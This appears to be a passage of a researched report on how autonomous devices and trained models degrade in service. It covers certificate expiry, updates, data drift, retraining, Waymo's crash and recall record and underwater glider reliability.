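A device can also fail because people stop maintaining something it depends on. The Antarctic stations run on a version of the Debian operating system that its developers no longer maintain. The stations' GPS correction will work only until the next rollover in November 2038. In January of that year, many older Unix-based systems will also reach the largest number of seconds they can store. Newer GPS modules can use a signal whose week number won't roll over until 2137, but fitting them means visiting each station. If a manufacturer has stopped making the original part, the replacement may need new software and tests.

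Expiry dates can disable equipment that otherwise works. In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecasts, small devices that play internet video on a television, stopped working worldwide. A security certificate, a digital document that helps one device verify another, had expired after ten years and caused the failure. Google began selling the model in 2015, so an ordinary test would have taken about a decade to reveal the problem, though testers could have found it sooner by setting the clock forward. Google restored the devices with updates.

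The Chromecasts were in people's homes and connected to the internet, but a remote device with an expired certificate might refuse the connection that would deliver a new one. Certificates expire to limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, so making them permanent would create a different risk. For a device that has to work alone for 15 years, the maker could provide a second way to renew the certificate and test it before release.

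Lack of support matters most for security. When Microsoft ended routine support for Windows 10 in October 2025, computers running it still worked as reliably as before, but their owners could no longer count on free fixes for newly discovered vulnerabilities. Normal use might trigger a vulnerability once in a million years, but an attacker who knows about it can choose the input that triggers it in every copy within reach. A low failure rate in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a device is secure, and the evidence gets weaker as people discover more flaws.

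### Whether to update

Software updates are the usual remedy for all these problems. Without a satellite link, the Antarctic operators would probably have lost another year or two of data. *Machine Failing* argues that armies should update software often and involve its users early, and cites as a success the software that the US military used in the 2021 Kabul airlift. One operation is limited evidence, but if Patriot's programmers had been in closer contact with its users, they might have learned how long the missile batteries were running.

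But an update also changes the system that testers approved. Patriot's software changed six times during the conflict, and each installation put a battery out of action for an hour or two. If Skeel is right, one of the changes to adapt the system to Scuds also made the clock error dangerous. It was reasonable to want a more accurate clock, but the programmers had to make the change in about half a dozen places, and missing any of them could make the result worse than keeping the old code.

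A faulty update can also reach a whole fleet before anyone notices. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than two hours, but many machines needed someone to repair them by hand. Repairing an Antarctic station by hand requires a flight and good weather, and sometimes has to wait another year.

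Companies can limit the damage by updating a few devices first. If an operator updates 100 of its 10,000 devices and sees no problems, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that the update harms fewer than about 3% of devices, which could still mean about 300 across the fleet. Longer trials catch more of the faults that take time to appear, but a two-week trial would not reveal a counter that overflows after 248 days. Long trials are harder to justify for urgent security fixes, because attackers may already be using the flaw. The operator should also keep the old version available and, as Coyle and colleagues advise, check above all that an update cannot cut the device's link to its operator.

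A device without a network link avoids faulty updates and remote attacks, but it keeps every fault it left the factory with. Leaving out the link may be a good choice for a simple device with a short life, such as a fuze that has to work for 15 seconds, but it is a poor one for a device that depends on dates, satellite signals or certificates and has to last for decades. A maker that leaves out the link could at least list the known expiry dates, test the device with its clock set past each of them, and set its retirement date before the first expiry date at which it fails. If the device has to retire itself, it will need a timer that a wrong GPS date cannot set back.

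## Sensors and trained models when the surroundings change

Testers can find a date fault by setting a device's clock forward, but they cannot test the device on a street as it will look in five years. This matters for devices that recognise their surroundings with a trained model, a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the model answers most of the examples correctly. In most devices, these numbers do not change after training.

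Training keeps any pattern that leads to correct answers, including patterns that will not last. If most of the army trucks in the training pictures are green, a model may learn to rely partly on the colour. If it does, it will miss more trucks once the army repaints them sand-coloured, even though the program has not changed.

An ordinary test does not reveal this weakness. Engineers usually test a model on examples held back from training, but these come from the same period as the training examples and contain the same temporary patterns. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens* that a model can therefore do well in such a test and still fail on later data.

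### Changes in inputs, frequencies and correct answers

Imagine a roadside detector that photographs each passing vehicle and raises an alarm if it is an army truck. Holzinger and Colletti describe three kinds of drift, and each could affect this detector:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. Snow covers the trucks, or dirt covers the lens, so the pictures no longer look like those in the training set. The correct answer for any given picture stays the same.
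- Label shift is a change in how often each answer is correct. The army leaves the area and its trucks become rare, though each one looks the same as before.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer. The army sells its old trucks to farmers, so a picture that used to show an army truck now shows a civilian one.

In the usual notation, X is the input and Y is the correct answer. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), the chance of each answer for a given input. Label shift changes P(Y), and concept drift changes P(Y | X). Real changes often combine these shifts. For example, an army that leaves and sells its trucks locally causes both label shift and concept drift.

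The sale of the trucks would be the hardest of these changes to notice. The pictures would look exactly as they did before, so they would contain no sign that the detector's answers had become wrong.

### When targets become rare

Suppose the detector recognises 99% of army trucks and raises a false alarm for 1% of other vehicles. The table shows what happens when 100,000 vehicles pass.

| | 1 vehicle in 10 is an army truck | 1 vehicle in 1,000 is an army truck |
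|---|---|---|
| Army trucks | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 9,900 | 99 |
| Other vehicles | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms | 900 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 92% | 9% |

The detector is correct 99% of the time in both cases. But when trucks are rare, about 10 of every 11 alarms are false, and so are about 10 of every 11 actions the device takes if it acts on alarms without human confirmation. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

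An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a vehicle is an army truck by 99, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If one vehicle in 10 is a truck, the odds that an alarm is correct are 11 to 1, but if one in 1,000 is a truck, they are only about 1 to 10. For 90% of alarms to be correct in the second case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,100. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would require testing the detector on about 27,000 vehicles that are not army trucks without a false alarm.

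A test set that is half trucks and half other vehicles can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To predict how many of the alarms will be correct in service, the buyer also needs to know how common trucks will be, and that can change after delivery.

### Tests of models on later data

Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common types of model on 32 datasets (*Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, 2022). The models predicted flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. For each of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it on data from a later random date, and compared its error with its error at the time of training.

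The error grew with time in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew, so a user who watched only the average would miss the change.

The 91% figure does not apply to trained models in general, because airports and shares supplied 26 of the 32 data sets and none of the tasks involved recognising objects. It also does not show how large the losses were. Vela and colleagues treat "AI aging" as separate from drift because some models failed on data that looked steady. This seems too strong, since an unchanged model gives the same answer to the same input. Its error can grow only if the data change, even if the change is too subtle to see on a chart. The study does show that a change can ruin one model and barely affect another. On the Basel weather data,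 a neural network began to fail after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for models trained on earlier data and tested on later data. It has six tasks, some of which use images. With ordinary training, accuracy at telling male from female students in American school yearbook photographs fell from 98% to 79.5% when models trained on pictures from before 1970 were tested on later ones. Accuracy at identifying land use in satellite images fell only from 58% to 54%. The paper gives an average drop of 20%, but its main results for ordinary training show an average drop of about 11.5 points, or 15% of the starting score. None of the 13 training methods it compared was consistently better than ordinary training.

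A fall in accuracy may also mean that the task has become harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) re-examines the yearbook photographs and describes a case in which accuracy dropped but the model was still 90% as accurate as an ideal reference model. Retraining could recover little of such a loss. Yao and colleagues had checked their own results by training on the later data as well, and concluded that drift caused the falls they measured. Both findings can be right for different years.

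In *Constellation Dataset*, the study closest to the roadside detector, Turkcan, Zang and colleagues (2024) used a camera high above a junction in Manhattan. They trained one model on images from 2019 and 2020 and another on images from 2023, then tested both on each period. They measured average precision, which reaches 100 when a model finds every object without false alarms.

| Trained on | Tested on | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
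|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 2019–2020 | 99.0 | 74.4 |
| 2019–2020 | 2023 | 93.5 | 77.8 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| 2023 | 2019–2020 | 97.2 | 59.7 |

The older model's score for vehicles fell by 5.5 points in about three years. Its score for pedestrians rose slightly, so an operator who tracked only that score would have seen no problem. Yet the newer model scored ten points higher on the same 2023 images. Some of this advantage may come from better training images, because the 2023 images were taken 20 seconds apart, while the older ones were taken a tenth of a second apart and nearly repeated one another. One junction is a small sample, but the experiment directly measured performance at a fixed camera whose surroundings changed.

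Adding sensors does not necessarily prevent a model from losing accuracy when conditions change. *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a model that classifies the posture of cattle using several body-worn sensors. Trained on data from 2024, the model did worse on data from 2025. Even the movement signals from the collars differed clearly between the two years, so the weather was not the only cause. The change affected many of the signals together, much like a common-cause failure.

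### Whether pretrained models lose less

Engineers increasingly start from a pretrained model, one already trained on a huge general collection of pictures or text. Such a model might rely less on patterns specific to one period. Holzinger and Colletti tested this by leaving pretrained models unchanged and training only a small final layer for each task.

The pretrained models lost 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy on yearbook photographs from later years. The larger convolutional networks, a standard type of image model that the researchers trained from scratch, lost nearly 14, but the pretrained models had started out less accurate. The simplest network lost only 7.1 points, yet its final accuracy was about 62%, compared with about 79% for the larger convolutional networks.

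The same trade-off appeared when models predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. The pretrained models' errors grew less but started at 0.81 or higher on the study's scale. The errors of the networks that fitted the reviews best started at about 0.68 and rose to about 0.82, roughly where the best pretrained model had started. In a third task, sorting scientific papers by subject, two of the pretrained models lost about twice as much performance as the rest.

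Larger collections of training data also go out of date. CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures and text, learned from data up to 2020. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP was about 8% less accurate than more recently trained models at matching pictures and text from 2021 and 2022.

Pretraining therefore seems to slow the loss in some tasks but not prevent it. The models in these studies are small by 2026 standards. The largest current models might hold up better, but a small battery-powered device could not run them.

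### Models that stayed accurate

Some models lose little accuracy over time. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023) tested a model that uses ships' radio tracking signals to detect when crews deliberately switch off their transmitters. A version trained only on January's data averaged 99.67% accuracy over the rest of the year, while versions retrained every month averaged 99.75%. The January version made about a third more errors, but errors were rare for both. These results cover only one year, so they don't show how accurate the model would be after ten.

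Vela and colleagues found that the errors of some models of hospital waiting times and weather hardly changed for several years, even though the number of patients gradually fell. Most models in the paper-sorting task lost only about three points on data from later years.

Published averages probably make drift look worse than it is, because Wild-Time included only data sets that showed a large fall in accuracy. Yao and colleagues left out a rainfall data set because it showed no clear gap. A model trained on earlier months scored 46.1% on later ones, compared with 47.6% for one trained on a mixture of months. Nobody knows what share of all deployed models drift badly, and it can't be worked out from these studies.

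### Dirt, wear, seasons and new objects

A sensor can become less accurate even when its surroundings stay the same. Dust or scratches blur a camera's picture, and a knock can turn the camera so that its calibration, the record of where it points, is wrong. If the camera turns by one degree, an object 100 metres away appears about 1.7 metres from its true position, roughly half the width of a traffic lane. A car that combines this camera with a correctly aligned radar may detect two objects where there is only one, or place one object in the wrong lane.

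*DriveE2E* (2025) compared driving models trained on different datasets and attributed most of the drop in vehicle recognition to differences in the sensor data and a smaller part to the surroundings. Replacing a broken camera with a different type could therefore reduce accuracy even if the new camera is better.

Even mild sensor damage may reduce a trained model's accuracy. *BATCLIP* (2024) measured CLIP's accuracy on pictures with artificial faults such as noise. For most kinds of fault, the mildest level tested reduced accuracy noticeably, and with the heaviest noise one version of CLIP identified only 38% of simple pictures correctly. Artificial noise is only a rough substitute for years of dirt and wear. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides driving videos in matching clean and degraded versions, which will make it easier to compare models, but its faults are also artificial.

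Seasons are more predictable than damage, but a test lasting a few weeks can miss most of them. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) trained driving models in one condition and tested how they drove in another.

| Change after training | Average loss of driving accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Cars to animals on the road | 10% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
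| Day to night | 31% |
| Countryside to city | 31% |
| Night to day | 67% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |

Models trained at night lost much more performance by day than models trained by day lost at night. The loss from autumn to spring is so much larger than the loss from summer to spring that it may partly reflect the particular data used. Even so, a maker who trained and tested a device in autumn could not safely assume that it would work six months later.

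Zachary Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that armies cannot always predict the climate, plants and buildings where they will use a weapon. His example is Russia's Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle that struggled in Syria to spot enemies more than about two kilometres away. The case is weak evidence of drift, because the Uran-9 also had unreliable suspension parts and could not use its sensors while moving, both of which look like ordinary design faults.

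### When an opponent causes the change

Unlike weather, an opponent can respond to a device by deliberately creating the conditions in which it fails, much as an attacker exploits a software flaw. Past failure rates then no longer predict much. The opponent may also begin only after seeing the device in use, so no test before delivery can include that response.

The best-known recent case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a US House subcommittee in March 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, he said, Russian jamming had reduced the hit rate to 6%. At those rates, the average number of shells needed per hit rose from about 1.4 to about 17. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that confidential Ukrainian assessments put the success rate below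 10%, and that Ukraine had stopped using the shells in 2023.

Both accounts describe a collapse, but they may be based on the same Ukrainian data. The assessments are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many shells they covered or how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. The 6% figure is less certain than the collapse itself. The shell had not worn out, and its software may have been the same throughout. Even an accurate test against the first week's jamming could have been useless two months later.

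Computer security provides a more recent and better-measured example. Some malicious programs generate new web addresses to contact the people who control them, and security companies train models to recognise those addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three such models on data from successive years up to 2025. Models trained on 2017 data missed a large share of later malicious addresses. Those trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years. Retraining helped only until the attackers changed their methods again.

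Half of the addresses in those tests were malicious, a far higher proportion than in normal internet traffic. A much larger share of the alarms would therefore be false in use than in the tests, as with the rare army trucks.

### Detecting drift without correct answers

*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) describes two common ways to detect drift. One tracks the model's error rate, and the other compares the distribution of recent data with that of earlier data.

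Tracking errors is more reliable, but it requires knowing the correct answers. A temperature forecast can be checked the next day, but nothing that happens later shows whether a vehicle ignored by a roadside detector was an army truck. Even with human help, finding missed targets takes a lot of work. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is an army truck and the detection rate has fallen from 99% to 95%. Checking the alarms would not show the drop. Somebody would have to look through about 100,000 vehicles to find about five missed trucks, compared with about one before the drop.

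Comparing inputs doesn't require correct answers, but it cannot detect pure concept drift, such as the sale of the trucks to farmers. It can also raise an alarm about harmless changes, since some models stay accurate while their data drift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that drift detectors generally do worse when the change is gradual, and that they face trade-offs between catching drift, avoiding false alarms and responding quickly. A device left outside for years is likely to face gradual change, as plants grow or its lens gets dirty.

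The roadside detector could also count its own alarms, but the count alone would not show whether army trucks had become rare or the detector was missing most of them. It raises about 108 alarms per 1,000 vehicles when one vehicle in ten is an army truck, and about 11 when one in 1,000 is. But it would also raise about 11 if one in ten were still a truck and its detection rate had fallen from 99% to 2%.

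A model's own confidence is another possible warning sign. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested this on 546 camera traps, cameras left in the wild to photograph passing animals, with BioCLIP 2, a pretrained model that can recognise more than 800,000 species. The model was over 90% accurate at 161 sites, but only 50% to 80% accurate at 162 others. Its average confidence was moderately related to its accuracy, with many exceptions. A biologist could not rely on that confidence to tell where the model was working well, and a device checking itself would have the same problem.

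### Retraining

According to Vela and colleagues, regular retraining requires a signal that it is time to retrain, a reliable automatic method, and constant access to recent correct answers. A device that works alone may have none of these.

The camera-trap study shows how retraining can fail even when the labels are correct. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's pictures into periods of about a month. After each period, they retrained the model on all the labelled pictures so far, then tested it on pictures from the next period. They compared several methods at 20 sites, giving every species equal weight.

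| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, unchanged | 75.8% |
| Simple retraining | 53.2% |
| Careful retraining | 82.2% |
| Careful retraining with pictures from every period, including later ones | 90.4% |

Simple retraining made the model worse at all 20 sites. A camera records only the animals that happen to appear, and across the 546 cameras the two most common species made up about 71% of the pictures on average. So the retrained model named common animals too often. The careful method changed only a small part of the model and compensated for the shortage of pictures of rare species, but it still did worse than the unchanged model at five of the 20 sites.

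Deciding when to retrain was also difficult. Jeon and colleagues tried two methods that used only information available at the time, and neither was much better than guessing. Always making the right choice would have improved accuracy by about 11%. At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, models that stopped learning after the first quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% accuracy on later pictures, below the 76.2% for models that never retrained. Those that stopped after three-quarters averaged 82.7%. This suggests that a little retraining can be worse than none, although the comparison is rough because the later pictures were not the same in each case.

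Adjusting a model without fully retraining it may not be enough. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a model that monitors an industrial test plant for attacks. The model was trained on data from 2015 and performed much worse in later years. Recalibrating it did not solve the problem, probably because the plant had changed, and the researchers concluded that full retraining was the most reliable option. Garg and colleagues cut the computing needed to update their image-and-text models by a factor of 2.5 by continuing training from the previous version and mixing in old data, but this method still needs new data.

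A device can wait to ask for help until something looks unfamiliar. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) proposed averaging each day's pictures from a trail camera and comparing the result with the backgrounds in the training set. An unfamiliar background would trigger retraining. The comparison could detect a fallen tree or a change of season, but not a new species in front of a familiar background.

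A model could also label new pictures and learn from those labels, but it would then learn its own mistakes too. Turkcan and colleagues had a model label about 50,000 new pictures of the junction and used them for the first stage of training. The results were good, but the second stage used pictures that people had labelled.

Retraining also produces a new version of the model, which has the usual risks of an update, and the old test results apply only partly to it.

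### Refusing to act

A device could instead stop when conditions differ from those in its tests. Some limits are easy to check. If a driving model has been tested only on summer days, its maker can use a clock to prevent it from driving at night or in other seasons. The maker can also use a map to limit where it drives.

Recognising unfamiliar conditions from the sensor data is less reliable, because the device has to estimate how unusual an input is, and a model can be confident when it is wrong. The maker also has to set a limit on how unusual an input can be before the device stops. If the limit is too strict, the device may refuse to work for most of the winter, and if it is too loose, the device will act on pictures it cannot interpret. The maker can choose a sensible limit only by testing it on unfamiliar conditions, which means guessing in advance what they will be.

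Refusing to act on unfamiliar inputs can fail completely under label shift or concept drift. When army trucks become rare (label shift), each vehicle still looks familiar, and so does a truck that now belongs to a farmer (concept drift). The device would not refuse, although most of its alarms would be false. Someone would still have to be paying attention years later to notice the change, and would need a working link to tell the device.

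Refusing to act can also be dangerous. A driverless car that stops in a tunnel creates a new danger. A weapon that does not fire usually harms fewer bystanders than one that fires at the wrong target, but an opponent who learns what makes it refuse can use that to disable it. An army may therefore be tempted to make the weapon less likely to refuse when the surroundings are least like those in the tests.

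## Failure records of vehicles, aircraft and ocean robots in service

Some devices do not get worse in service. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo's own comparison, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

### Waymo's crash record

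Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash reports and state traffic counts in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The last column of the table accounts for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treats the human rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
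|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. It does not count deaths separately. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, whoever was at fault.

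The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study that put it at 80% after 7.1 million miles. Waymo reported 82% through December 2025, and the figure was still 82% six months and 100 million miles later. These are running totals, so the newest miles must have had roughly the same rate as the older ones. Waymo (2025) changes its data and methods between releases, so the comparison is not exact, but a large deterioration would probably have shown.

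Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers. IIHS reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, from 2021 to 2024, and kept only those for crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

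They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers had to judge which crashes to count, but they would have had to count about 200 for Waymo's rate to match the human one. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

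The two studies' results differ for San Francisco. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies cover different years and count different crashes, but the choice of human benchmark also matters a great deal. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67). The human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reported reduction is much larger in San Francisco. The whole fleet's rate would be 66% lower than even the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest of the five.

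Another dispute concerns crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82% with no such correction. Minor bumps are a poor basis for comparison, because Waymo has to report many that a human driver would ignore. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

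The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

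The choice of roads limits the result more seriously. The human benchmark excludes freeways and does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The record is therefore strong evidence about city streets in mild climates, but little evidence about winter driving in snowy cities such as Minneapolis.

Official data do not allow the same calculation for any other company, because companies do not have to publish their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily. IIHS counted 50 crashes that were probably reportable for Cruise, a General Motors company, and ten for Zoox, which Amazon owns, but neither record can be judged without knowing how far the cars drove.

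### Faults that every car shared

Waymo's cars also have faults that barely affect their crash rate. In November 2025 NHTSA released a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. In one case, the car passed while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo updated its software that month and later issued a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software change. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district recorded at least five more cases after the update.

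The problem continued into 2026. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed in nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations it was examining had happened after the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The failure rate can't be calculated from these violations because Waymo has not said how many stopped buses its cars handled correctly. Crash rates also don't count cars that illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone, even though the law forbids passing because a child may step out.

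On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, 2026). Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait.

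This was a common-cause failure in a resource outside the cars. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and ten workers can each answer 120 requests an hour. The workers then receive 500 requests an hour and can handle 1,200. If every car starts asking three times an hour, 3,000 requests arrive each hour and the queue grows by 1,800 an hour. Years of ordinary service would not reveal the problem, because each car works well as long as the others don't need help at the same time.

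Another shared fault was that, on faster roads, the cars could recognise standing water and slow down but still drive into it. On 20 April 2026 a flooded creek in San Antonio swept away an empty Waymo, which crews recovered four days later. Another empty car had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April (WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026)). The recall covered 3,791 cars, an estimated 100% of which had the defect (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026)). Waymo was still planning its San Antonio service in December 2025, so the fault came to light soon after the fleet moved to a new environment.

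Waymo restricted operations across its whole fleet on the day of the April flood, but quick restrictions did not solve a problem on freeways. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 cases of cars driving into closed freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. It had already stopped using freeways while it worked on a fix (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026)).

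Similar incidents followed that autumn. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight Waymos entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The company added restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars did the same on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using them across the country. It filed a new recall, covering 4,488 cars, on 19 November.

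None of those 11 incidents caused a collision, so they too are missing from the crash rate. The cars can have both a low crash rate and repeated recalls because they avoid most of the mistakes that human drivers make every day, but if one car's software mishandles an unusual situation, the other cars are likely to mishandle it too.

### Underwater gliders

Robots at sea are much harder to reach than taxis. An underwater glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn this motion into slow forward travel. It measures the ocean for weeks or months and contacts its operators by satellite when it surfaces.

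Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, collected records of 205 missions by 56 gliders from 12 European laboratories between 2008 and 2012. Technical problems ended 63 missions early, and ten gliders never came back. A deep-water glider had only about a 50% chance of completing a 90-day mission, so faults usually ended its mission before its energy supply ran out.

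Leaks caused 15 of the early endings, power or battery faults caused nine, and failed buoyancy pumps caused six. Fourteen of the 15 leaks were in one make, the Slocum. Brito and colleagues suggest that this was because users opened Slocums more often and disturbed their seals, while the manufacturer usually serviced the rival Seaglider. If so, maintenance caused some of the leaks.

Losses depended heavily on location. Five of the ten lost gliders were Seagliders in Arctic or Antarctic waters, where a rescue ship could rarely reach them. A crew might have needed only a short trip to collect a glider with the same fault off the coast of Spain.

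The risk of a mission ending early was highest in the first 15 days for deep gliders and the first five days for shallow ones, then stayed almost constant. Gliders may still become less reliable with age, but this would be hard to detect because few missions lasted more than a few months and crews could service the gliders between missions.

The developers of a third make, the Spray, thought these results too pessimistic. *Spray Underwater Glider Operations* (Rudnick, Davis and Sherman, 2016) reported 297 missions totalling 77 years at sea. Nine gliders were lost, and 49 missions had a critical problem, meaning one that affected the glider's flight. The chance of reaching 100 days without a critical problem was 83%.

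Brito and colleagues counted missions that ended early, whereas Rudnick and colleagues counted critical problems, even though a Spray with one might still finish its mission. Rudnick and colleagues also left out 66 missions of less than five days. Of these, 38 were tests meant to be short, but the other 28 ended early because of a problem or a suspected one. Counting those 28 as failures would lower the 100-day figure to about 76%, which is still well above the European result.

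Skill probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Spray team had designed its gliders and could fix their faults, while the European laboratories had bought theirs. Rudnick and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. Because the Spray figures reflect what an expert team can achieve, the European figures are a better guide for an ordinary buyer.

A fleet can also be more dependable than its members. From 2009 the Spray team kept gliders on three routes off California and got 97% of the coverage it wanted by replacing each returning glider with a freshly serviced one. Brito and colleagues calculate that a user who could not replace failed gliders would need ten deep gliders for a 95% chance that at least one would last 180 days. Sending out four at a time and changing them every 25 days would give a 93% chance of covering almost a whole year. Both calculations assume that gliders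 fail independently, so a fault common to all of them would lower the real chances.

### Military drones and ground robots

The US Air Force's Predator drone became much safer in service. The Washington Post reported in June 2014 that the Predator's rate of the most serious accidents was 13.7 per 100,000 flight hours in its first dozen years and 4.79 from 2009. The chance of such an accident on a 20-hour flight therefore fell from about one in 365 to about one in 1,000. Remote pilots flew the Predator, so its record is only partly about an autonomous device.

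The newspaper attributed the improvement partly to the Air Force becoming better at flying drones. In about 2009 the US military also raised the damage threshold for a serious accident from $1 million to $2 million, which would lower the rate without any change in the aircraft. The effect was probably small, because a Predator cost about $4 million and a destroyed one counted under either threshold.

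Early ground robots were much less reliable. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of 15 models used by soldiers and rescue teams, most of them under remote control. The robots ran for an average of six to 20 hours between failures. At a constant failure rate, even the best would have had only about a 30% chance of working for 24 hours without a failure. Many had been designed for a narrow range of conditions, and common problems included unstable control systems and limited radio range. These figures are old and a poor guide to current robots.

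### How fleets improve

In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that reliability growth, the improvement that comes from correcting faults, followed a simple power law in several kinds of equipment:

N(T) = aT^b.

In the formula N = aT^b, N is the expected total number of failures after the whole fleet has run for a combined time T, and a and b are constants that engineers estimate from the record. The failure rate at that point is abT^(b−1), which is b times the average rate so far. The failure rate falls as the fleet runs if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1, and rises if b is above 1.

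The growth model's formula looks like the cumulative hazard in the Weibull model, where t is the age of a single device that fails once. But T in the growth model is the running time of a fleet that people keep repairing and changing. Each car in the fleet could be wearing out while the fleet improves, if engineers remove design faults faster than parts decay.

Six of the nine Spray glider losses, for example, came in the first half of the 77 years at sea. For the power law to match this, (1/2)^b must equal 2/3, so b is about 0.58. The loss rate at the end would then be about 0.07 a year, or one loss in about 15 years at sea, compared with an average of one in 8.6. Halving the rate again would take about five times as much total time at sea.

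Nine losses are too few to establish the trend. If the true loss rate had never changed, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about half the time. But the rate of critical problems also fell, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The growth model works only if the operator counts failures the same way throughout, finds their causes, and installs corrections on the devices that remove more faults than they add. The devices also have to keep doing similar work in similar places. Moving a robotaxi fleet to a city with flash floods may expose faults that could not have appeared in its earlier driving, and the fleet's failure rate can then jump above the curve.

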